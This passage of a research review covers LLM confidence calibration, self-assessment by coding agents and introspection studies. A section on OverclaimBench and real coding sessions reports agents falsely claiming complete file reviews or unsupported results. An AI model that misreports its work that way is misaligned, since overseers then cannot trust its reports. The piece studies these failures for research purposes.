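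To check whether the models' choices followed their stated confidence, the researchers grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, from −$8 to $8. For each group, they found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. The models chose roughly rationally given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

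The thresholds also revealed how much the models avoided risk. At its threshold, a rational decision-maker is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *w* is its current wealth in dollars and *u* is the value it places on having a given amount. It follows that losing a dollar counts *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as gaining one. A threshold of 50% weighs gains and losses equally, while a threshold of 75% gives a loss three times the weight of a gain. All of the models were risk-averse at every level of wealth. Most were less so when they had lost more than $2, a pattern that weakly resembles the way people take more risks after losses.

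Risk aversion helps explain why a small change in confidence had a large effect on Sonnet 3.5. If a model's estimates cluster around 80% and its threshold is 75%, lowering every estimate by ten points turns most acceptances into refusals, whereas with a threshold of 50% the same drop would change almost no decisions. Here, caution happened to compensate for overconfidence, but a model with accurate estimates and the same caution would have given up expected profit by turning down contracts with, say, a 60% chance of success.

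Some of this caution may have come from the instructions, which told the models to decline any contract if they were "not confident" of success. A model that took this literally would require a better than 50% chance of success even if it were not generally averse to risk.

The evidence for rational decision-making is also weaker than it first appears. A model that accepts almost every contract will seem to follow a threshold consistently, because any threshold below most of its estimates predicts almost all of its decisions. The researchers also checked that each model preferred more money to less, but this follows from the equation whenever the thresholds lie between 0 and 100%. Models like Sonnet 3.5 are more informative because they declined many contracts, mostly those they had given lower chances of success.

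Even in those cases, the model wrote its probability and then its decision on the same line, so it may have chosen a decision to fit the number. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoided this problem by having models answer a question and state their confidence before they knew that they would choose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. For four models without reasoning, confidence on a labelled scale predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

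These results suggest that a model's self-report is a better guide to what it will do than to whether it will succeed. If a model puts its chances of success at 80%, it will probably take a one-dollar bet on the task, but it may well fail more than 20% of the time.

Higher stakes might weaken even the link between models' stated confidence and their behaviour. Wang and colleagues let ten models answer or decline questions, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. When the penalty was no more than about five times the reward, the models' choices mostly matched their stated confidence. At higher penalties they still answered almost every question, even though a penalty of 100 times the reward makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is at least 99%.

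GPT-5-nano, for example, stated an average confidence of 51% on very hard academic questions at penalties of 10 or more, yet only 19% of its choices matched the rule. When the researchers applied the rule to its stated confidence to make the choices instead, its average loss nearly disappeared. Barkan and colleagues' experiment did not test whether the models would adjust to unequal rewards and penalties, because the two were always equal in its contracts.

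### Confidence during software repairs

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem, explores the project's code and changes it. Hidden tests then check the result. Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the problems and allowed each model up to 70 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) per problem.

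After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually resolving the problem. After submitting its repair, it gave one more estimate, its after-the-fact confidence. The researchers told the models that they were being evaluated on the accuracy of their estimates, not their skill at repairs. The experiment covered five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting GPT 5.1 twice because it was run both with and without reasoning.

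Contrary to the researchers' expectations, most models' predictions did not improve as the models learned more about each problem. All of the models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would fail, then became worse at it than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on the problems they would solve and more slowly on the others, but it kept rising on those, which later narrowed the gap. Several of these models recovered much of this ability when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished repair. Most of the OpenAI models improved gradually.

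Whether confidence rises or falls may depend on the agents and the tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), the agents' average confidence fell from 77% halfway through long tasks to 65% at the end, still well above their 31% success rate.

The four reasoning set-ups (o1, GPT 5.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5) were about as overconfident as the others or more so, and they discriminated between successes and failures about as well or worse. Only four of the ten set-ups discriminated significantly better after submitting than after the first tool call. GPT 5.1 was one of the four when it ran without reasoning, but not when it ran with it. More capable models didn't typically discriminate better either.

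### Correct repairs that failed the tests

All the repair results depend on tests that sometimes reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4% of those audited).

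In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things that the description didn't include. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.

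When a test rejects a correct repair, the researchers record a failure, which lowers the model's measured success rate and raises its measured overconfidence by the same amount. Suppose a model predicts success on 80% of problems and correctly repairs 70%, but the tests accept its repairs on only 60%. Its measured overconfidence is 20 points, when its real overconfidence is 10. Barkan and colleagues asked the models how likely it was that their changes had resolved the issue, so a model could have judged its repair correctly and still been counted as overconfident.

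The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, so they could add at most about 16 percentage points to a model's measured overconfidence, and only if the model repaired all 82 correctly and the tests rejected every repair. The real effect was probably smaller, since weaker models would have failed many of these problems anyway. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs the test itself, now labels the benchmark as flawed but mentions an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of the problems contain errors. The unaudited problems may also contain flaws, though OpenAI chose to audit the problems its model often failed.

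Faulty tests could also make discrimination look worse than it was, because a correct repair that the model was confident in would count as a confident failure. The tests could not have caused the Sonnet models' average confidence to rise during a task, since the researchers compared every estimate with the same final result. But some of that rise may have been justified if the models were making progress on repairs that the tests later rejected.

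OpenAI also found a fault with the opposite effect. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which suggests that those problems were in their training data. Memorized fixes raise the success rate and so reduce measured overconfidence. Neither OpenAI nor Barkan and colleagues estimated how much the two faults offset each other for the models in the repair experiment.

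These faults don't undermine the finding that models are overconfident, because every model was also overconfident on the short Python tasks, which come from a different collection. That collection may have faults too. Tests that reject correct code are most likely to be among the 193 problems that every model failed, and in the contract experiment a model would have lost money when such a test rejected its correct code.

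### Reasoning, human comparisons and newer models

Switching off hidden reasoning for the short tasks and the contracts may have made reasoning models look more overconfident. If such a model judges its ability by how it usually performs, it will overestimate itself when working without reasoning. The contract offers mentioned this restriction, but the prompt for the single tasks mentioned only that the model would have one attempt. The repair experiment did not have this limitation, and reasoning models did no better there, although it did not involve money. The researchers suggest repeating the contract experiment with longer tasks, which would test both conditions together.

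The study also had no human baseline, so it can't show whether the models were more overconfident than programmers would be. Barkan and colleagues point to earlier work with trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which models discriminated about as well as people or better. Programmers' forecasts for software repairs might differ considerably, but collecting them would be expensive.

The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old. More recent tests still mostly find overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), for example, GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all overestimated their success at coding.

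*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) is the closest replication of the in-advance predictions. It used tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. Models read only the task description and estimated their chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They measured actual success with 32 attempts per task. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model with 744 billion weights, with two models of 9 billion weights on TBLite, a mixed set of tasks, and on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

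| Model | Success rate, TBLite | Overconfidence, TBLite | Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2, the most capable model, was the least overconfident, mostly because it solved more tasks. Adding each model's overconfidence to its success rate on TBLite gives average predictions of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 80% for Qwen3.5-9B and 77% for Tmax-9B. These predictions differed far less than the success rates did.

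Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. It was 16 points less overconfident on TBLite than the original, and about 13 of those points came from solving more tasks. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had predicted its average success rate for every task, it would have scored about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. So even GLM-5.2's task-by-task estimates were slightly less accurate by this measure than its average success rate would have been. Suvarna and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results don't show whether the larger model was better at telling which tasks it would solve.

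*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then score their finished work from 0 to 100. Two newer proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored themselves about 20 points higher on average than hidden tests did. The prompt didn't define the scale, so part of this gap could reflect a different idea of what the score meant.

In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol also rated itself too high, while Claude Opus 5 mostly rated itself too low. Opus 5 had little room to overrate itself because it averaged 96.8% on the hidden tests. As with GLM-5.2, its performance may have risen to match its confidence.

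## Coding agents that judge their chances before, during and after a task

In the repair experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the model that did the work also estimated its own chance of success. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two jobs in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One agent tried to solve a programming task, and a second agent, built on the same model but with its own instructions, estimated the first agent's chance of success.

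The researchers call this estimate P(IS), the probability that "I succeed". It extends P(IK) from factual questions to long tasks, and is the probability that an agent built on model *M* succeeds at task *t*, given the information *I* available to the judge. The "I" in "I succeed" is slightly misleading, because the judge predicts the success of another instance of the same model.

### What the judge could see

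The tasks were 100 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. The models were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. What the judge could see depended on the stage:

- Before the attempt, it had the task description and the project's code and history. It could read and search them, but could not run code or change anything.
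- During the attempt, it saw what the first agent had done so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run.
- After the attempt, it saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and could explore the project with the patch applied.

The researchers did not let the early judge run code, because it might have started solving the task and then judged its own partial solution instead of the task's difficulty.

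### Predictions before and after the attempt

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were overconfident by at least 34 points at both stages. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, so they barely distinguished harder tasks from easier ones. Seeing the patch made it less overconfident, but its AUROC stayed close to chance.

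The judges distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt, when they had less information. The evidence for this is weak, because each model solved only 22 to 35 of the tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Opus 4.5, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. No model's difference was statistically significant. All three differences point the same way, but that would happen by chance one time in four even if the comparisons were independent, and they weren't, because the models worked on the same tasks. The safer conclusion, which is still surprising, is that seeing the finished patch gave no clear benefit.

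### Why a finished patch can mislead

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch makes the judge focus on whether the code looks reasonable rather than on what makes the task hard. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the attempt, the judge gave a 45% chance of success. The main risk it identified was having to get the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath the browser, without being able to look it up. After seeing a patch, the judge found the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

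A patch can look coherent even when it gets a detail wrong. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge patches from 35 coding agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified problems. For the median agent, the judges accepted 40% to 66% of failed patches, depending on the judge. They were also more likely to accept a failed patch from a stronger agent than one from a weaker agent on the same problem.

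Some of those patches may have been correct, since the tests are imperfect. Another model disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that at least two judges had accepted. But it did not dispute test results more often for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain why stronger agents' failed patches were more convincing.

More capable models can be better judges of whether an attempt succeeded. For each task in TBLite, Suvarna and colleagues showed three models the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and asked each to pick the one most likely to have passed. Random picks would have passed 42% of the time, and a perfect judge's picks 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's own picks passed 54% of the time, and those of the much larger GLM-5.2 passed 65%. On one task from the harder Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, though only one had succeeded.

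Stronger models are better at catching failures, but their own failures are harder to catch. When a model judges its own work, greater capability therefore does not necessarily make its confidence after the task more accurate.

Records of earlier attempts may help identify failures when the work looks fine. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared stated confidence with estimates based on past experience in AppWorld, a test environment where failed runs tend to look clean. Averaged over four models, the AUROC was 0.72 for stated confidence and 0.86 for the experience-based estimates.

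### Confidence that fell during the work

During the attempt, the judges became less confident. The table gives the average estimate at each checkpoint, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | At 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) |

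Confidence fell on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and on 97% for Opus 4.5, which ended up underconfident. Kaddour and colleagues call this drop in confidence "cold feet".

Confidence fell in both successful and failed runs, so the drop gave little information about which attempts would succeed. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, overconfidence shrank from 32 points to 12, but AUROC stayed at 0.53, close to chance. Stopping every run in which the judge's confidence fell would have stopped successful attempts as well as failed ones.

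Opus 4.5's confidence fell more on tasks that the agent went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), so the drop was slightly misleading. Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose to 0.64, but the size of its drop in confidence was not significantly related to the outcome.

An agent that simply loses confidence as time passes could also appear to foresee failure, because long runs tend to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tested a small Qwen agent in three simulated environments. A predictor given only the number of steps the agent had taken and the amount of text it had written distinguished steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. Kaddour and colleagues removed much of this effect by comparing runs at the same fraction of their length.

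### Judging one's own work or another instance's

The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident as they worked. The difference may be because the Sonnet models were rating their own work, whereas the judge of Opus 4.5 was reading about another instance's work.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated code patches less accurately when the patches appeared as their own output. They had models write patches for SWE-bench problems and rate them. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as something to review, the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own previous reply, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The ratings of incorrect patches rose the most. In a related test with insecure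 code, the effect depended on the patch appearing in the conversation as the model's own output, and merely telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference.

This could at most partly explain why the Sonnet models kept gaining confidence on repairs that later failed, because the OpenAI models in the same experiment also rated their own work and did not show this trend. A new conversation doesn't guarantee good judgement, since the separate judges in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were close to chance after seeing the patch.

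Kaddour and colleagues also used harder tasks and a different Claude model than Barkan and colleagues did, and they told the mid-run judge to look for signs of confusion. Barkan and colleagues told the working model that it had more tool calls than it needed, which gave it a reason for optimism.

The averages also cover different stages of work. When a model in Barkan and colleagues' experiment submitted its repair early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to all later steps, so their late averages include finished repairs. The mid-run checkpoints in the other experiment include only unfinished work. Opus 4.5's average estimate was 17% three-quarters of the way through the run and 61% once the patch was complete. The estimates may therefore depend as much on whether the work looks finished as on who did it.

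Kaddour and colleagues checked for favouritism by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both judges rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches about 20 percentage points higher than Gemini's. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. GPT-5.2-Codex also solved more tasks overall, so its higher ratings may reflect better work rather than favouritism.

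Researchers could settle the question by asking the working agent and a new instance about the same run at the same step. Until someone does, self-judgement remains a plausible partial explanation for the Sonnet models' rising confidence.

### Asking the judge to look for bugs

In a variant of the final stage, Kaddour and colleagues told the judge to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate. This reduced overconfidence in all three models, though none became well calibrated.

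If confidence fell equally on all patches, calibration would improve but discrimination would not. Discrimination improves only if confidence falls more on the patches that fail, so the researchers measured the drop separately for correct and failed patches.

| Model | Overconfidence, ordinary review | Overconfidence, bug search | Drop on correct patches | Drop on failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
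|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 points | 26 points | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points | 40 points | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points | 20 points | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was nearly uniform. A simple statistical adjustment to its ordinary estimates reduced expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. The adjustment requires a record of outcomes but no further reading of the code.

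Gemini and Opus 4.5 lowered their confidence more on failed patches than on successful ones, which suggests they were finding real faults. In one task from OpenLibrary, a website that catalogues books, a search result was missing an identifier. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line fix was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-searching reviewer traced the data further and found that another function would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

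There were so few successes that even these two improvements could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Opus 4.5). The bug search also roughly doubled the cost of each review, from $0.23 to $0.52. If the improvements are real, they suggest that some of the models' overconfidence comes from not looking hard enough for bugs, and that the models can recognise some of their failures when told to search for them.

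### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent can also misreport the work it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to measure this. The paper defines overclaiming as describing, in the final response, an action or level of completion that the agent's own record contradicts, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or on whether the work turned out well.

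OverclaimBench has five review tasks, including a security audit of 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers ran 12 models up to 20 times on each task. They counted a file as read if at least one line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's tool results, so an agent could skim every file and still get full credit. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had opened.

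In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these runs and did not mention the gap in 27.5%, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. It admitted the gap in the other 19.6%. The results for the Claude and GPT models, with 100 runs each, are below.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
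|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |

Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability in either family on how often incomplete reviews were misleading. They planted faults in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

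In a further experiment with these six models, the researchers either required agents to delegate part of the review to other agents or forbade it. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. A coordinating agent may not know which files its helpers skipped, so it could make a false claim without intending to mislead.

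The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so these rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. But false reports are also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

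### False reports and mistaken beliefs

Suppose an agent opens 60 of 100 files and writes that it reviewed them all. Its report is false, whatever it believes about its skill, and a log of its tool calls is enough to show this. Another agent opens all 100, misses the main fault, and says it is 90% sure that it found everything important. Its account of the work is true, but it may be overconfident. Showing that would require many such predictions, since even a well-calibrated agent is sometimes wrong.

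Real cases are often harder to classify. In the study of real programming sessions, one agent added code to set up a database and said that this ensured the necessary tables would exist. It had made the change, but the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, so the claim looks more like an untested belief than an invented action. In the proof-checking task, some agents restated a faulty step in its correct form and then said they had checked the proof line by line. They may have mistaken the argument they were given for a familiar one.

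Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful without checking whether the agent did the work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. OverclaimBench did not test what causes the misleading reports. If the explanation is right, such training could also inflate the confidence that models state after a task, even when they have some internal sign that the work is incomplete.

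A tendency to misreport finished work would not so easily explain overconfidence before a task. The judges in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment predicted 64% to 99% success before there was any work to misreport. Those estimates could still reflect a habit of sounding confident, but they are better evidence that models misjudge their own ability than estimates made after the work is done.

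## Whether models draw on inside information when they judge themselves

An accurate self-report is weak evidence that a model is drawing on inside information, because the model may only be repeating what people have written about AI. A model that says it is good at programming and bad at multiplying large numbers may be right, but another model with similar training would probably say the same.

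Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that cues in the input must not be enough to pass a test of introspection, and that passing must require the model to represent its own internal states rather than just respond to the task. They re-examined a test in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Classifiers that could see only the input did just as well as the models.

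An outsider who can run a model a thousand times will learn a lot about it. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by having two models predict the behaviour of one of them. A typical task was to predict the second letter of what that model would write to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". Both models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

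The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. The table shows accuracy on types of task that weren't in the training data.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
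| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model had an advantage in predicting itself, so one model being better at prediction can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour, yet the model's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

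The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. When the models predicted features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by working out its answer internally, which would be possible for a single word but not for a whole story.

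These experiments were about what a model would say, and a model could predict its answer perfectly without knowing whether the answer was right.

### Choosing when to pass a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models can predict their own success without asking them to describe themselves. The method is adapted from studies that let animals skip a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of getting the team as many correct answers as possible.

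Each model first answered all the questions in an ordinary test. At the start of the game, it read a record of 50 other questions, which showed its own answers and whether the teammate had been right. It then chose whether to answer each new question itself or delegate it to the teammate. If a model has some sense of what it knows, it should tend to delegate the questions it got wrong in the ordinary test.

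A model might also delegate questions simply because they look hard. To rule this out, Ackerman statistically removed the influence of each question's subject, the type of answer it called for, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. Where a model's answer probabilities were available, Ackerman also removed the influence of the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining link between a model's choices and its earlier results is a partial correlation, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 if the link is perfect.

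Ackerman tested 17 models on difficult science questions and obscure factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Many models had a statistically significant partial correlation on at least one of the four sets, but few did on all of them, and none exceeded 0.3. A partial correlation of 0.3 means that earlier correctness accounts for about 9% of the variation in choices that the surface features don't explain. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same line of work, lists Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model as showing the effect on all four sets.

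A model can be confidently wrong, so correctness is only a rough measure of confidence. Ackerman also compared the choices with how widely each model had spread its probabilities across the options in the ordinary test. For the best model, the partial correlation between the two was nearly 0.5. Most of the models whose probabilities were available showed a significant correlation, which suggests that their choices drew on some internal signal of confidence.

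The models made little practical use of this sign. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above what either it or its teammate could achieve alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Some models strongly preferred either answering or delegating. GPT-5, running without reasoning, was especially reluctant to delegate, which may explain its weak result.

Models also misjudged what made questions difficult. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices by citing its score on the 50 earlier questions, although the record did not show that score. It put the score at 22% in one explanation and 64% in another.

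When Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were, their answers followed the surface features more closely than their choices in the game did, and usually followed the internal sign less closely. Models' choices may therefore reveal inside information that their self-reports leave out.

The case for privileged access is still incomplete. Ackerman could remove only the listed surface features, and the classifiers that Singh and colleagues used show that the input can contain a lot of information. A stricter test would train another model to predict the same choices from the questions alone. To check whether possible answers were competing directly with the option to delegate, Ackerman had models choose whether to delegate before they were allowed to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

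### Avoiding an answer given earlier

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed each model a question from the ordinary test, said that its earlier answer was wrong, and asked for a different one. The earlier answer was hidden, so to avoid repeating it, the model had to work out what it would have said. Ackerman sometimes called the earlier answer wrong when it was right, because the aim was to see whether the model changed its answer, not whether it improved.

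Models sometimes change their answers merely because the wording of the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this by telling them instead that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asking them to choose again. If a model changes its answer in a share *g* of cases in the game and a share *n* after the neutral message, its score is

(*g* − *n*)/(1 − *n*).

A model that changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% after the neutral message scores 0.375. A perfect score is 1, and the best models scored about 0.5.

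A higher rate of change could also come from choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to the decision. Ackerman tested each explanation on models for which answer probabilities were available:

- If a model chose at random, it would be right no more often than chance on the questions it had originally missed.
- If it picked implausible options, it would not favour the option it had ranked second in the ordinary test.
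- If it added noise, its probabilities would be more spread out than before.

None of these explanations fits the way GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on either the science or the factual questions. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running without reasoning, but only on the science questions. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 also changed their answers more often than the neutral message would explain, but their probabilities became more spread out, so they may have been adding noise.

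According to the interim report, when GPT-4.1 changed an answer, it switched to its former second choice 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones, compared with 33% for a random pick from the three remaining options. Overall, though, the report found only limited success and suggested that all but one of the models might be using another strategy to compensate for being unable to anticipate their answers.

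The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. A model that could anticipate its answers should find it easiest to avoid the ones it was most certain to give, so the models weren't reliably simulating themselves.

More recent models generally did better in both games, and Ackerman concludes that the evidence for these abilities has strengthened in models released since early 2024. In the Delegate Game, the trend was statistically significant on three of the four question sets, though Claude Opus 4.1, one of the newest models tested, did poorly. Newer models are also more capable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of release date from that of general capability. Different models did well in each game, which suggests that knowing whether one can answer and knowing what one will answer are separate skills. The newest models in the study date from August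 2025.

### Whether greater size helps

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) found a less consistent pattern when they asked 15 models to predict features of their own responses. Each model predicted which words it would associate with a given word, whether it would answer potentially sensitive requests, and which of four questions it would find hardest. The researchers then checked the predictions in separate conversations.

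Size seemed to help only with ranking questions by difficulty. Of two questions, the easier was the one the model answered correctly or, when the results were equally correct, the one it answered with less text. The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning made no difference, as reasoning models averaged 68.3% and their non-reasoning counterparts 68.7%.

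On word associations, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, but a model that always answered "no" would have scored above 50%, because most of the words presented did not appear in the models' lists. On sensitive requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32% of the time, although it was among the most capable models in the study.

More capable models tended to have higher average scores across the three tests (the correlation with general ability was 0.59), but there were large exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50%, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller and weaker model, averaged 58%. Some low scores may be due to models not following the required format, which the researchers counted as wrong predictions.

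Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a question it would get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote questions they could answer. One small Llama model wrote a question asking for the capital of France and explained that it might answer Berlin.

No model tried to predict another model's responses, so a high score would not have proved privileged access. The low scores are more informative, because inside information about its own behaviour should have helped a model with every one of these tasks.

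### Predicting one's own correctness

The experiments most relevant to judging ability use the two-model comparison to test predictions of correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions each of them would answer correctly in a broad test of academic knowledge. When the models saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen did about as well, at 78.2%.

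When the researchers also showed the models the answers, Qwen judged both its own and Llama's better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. So knowing the subject mattered more for judging a finished answer than having produced it.

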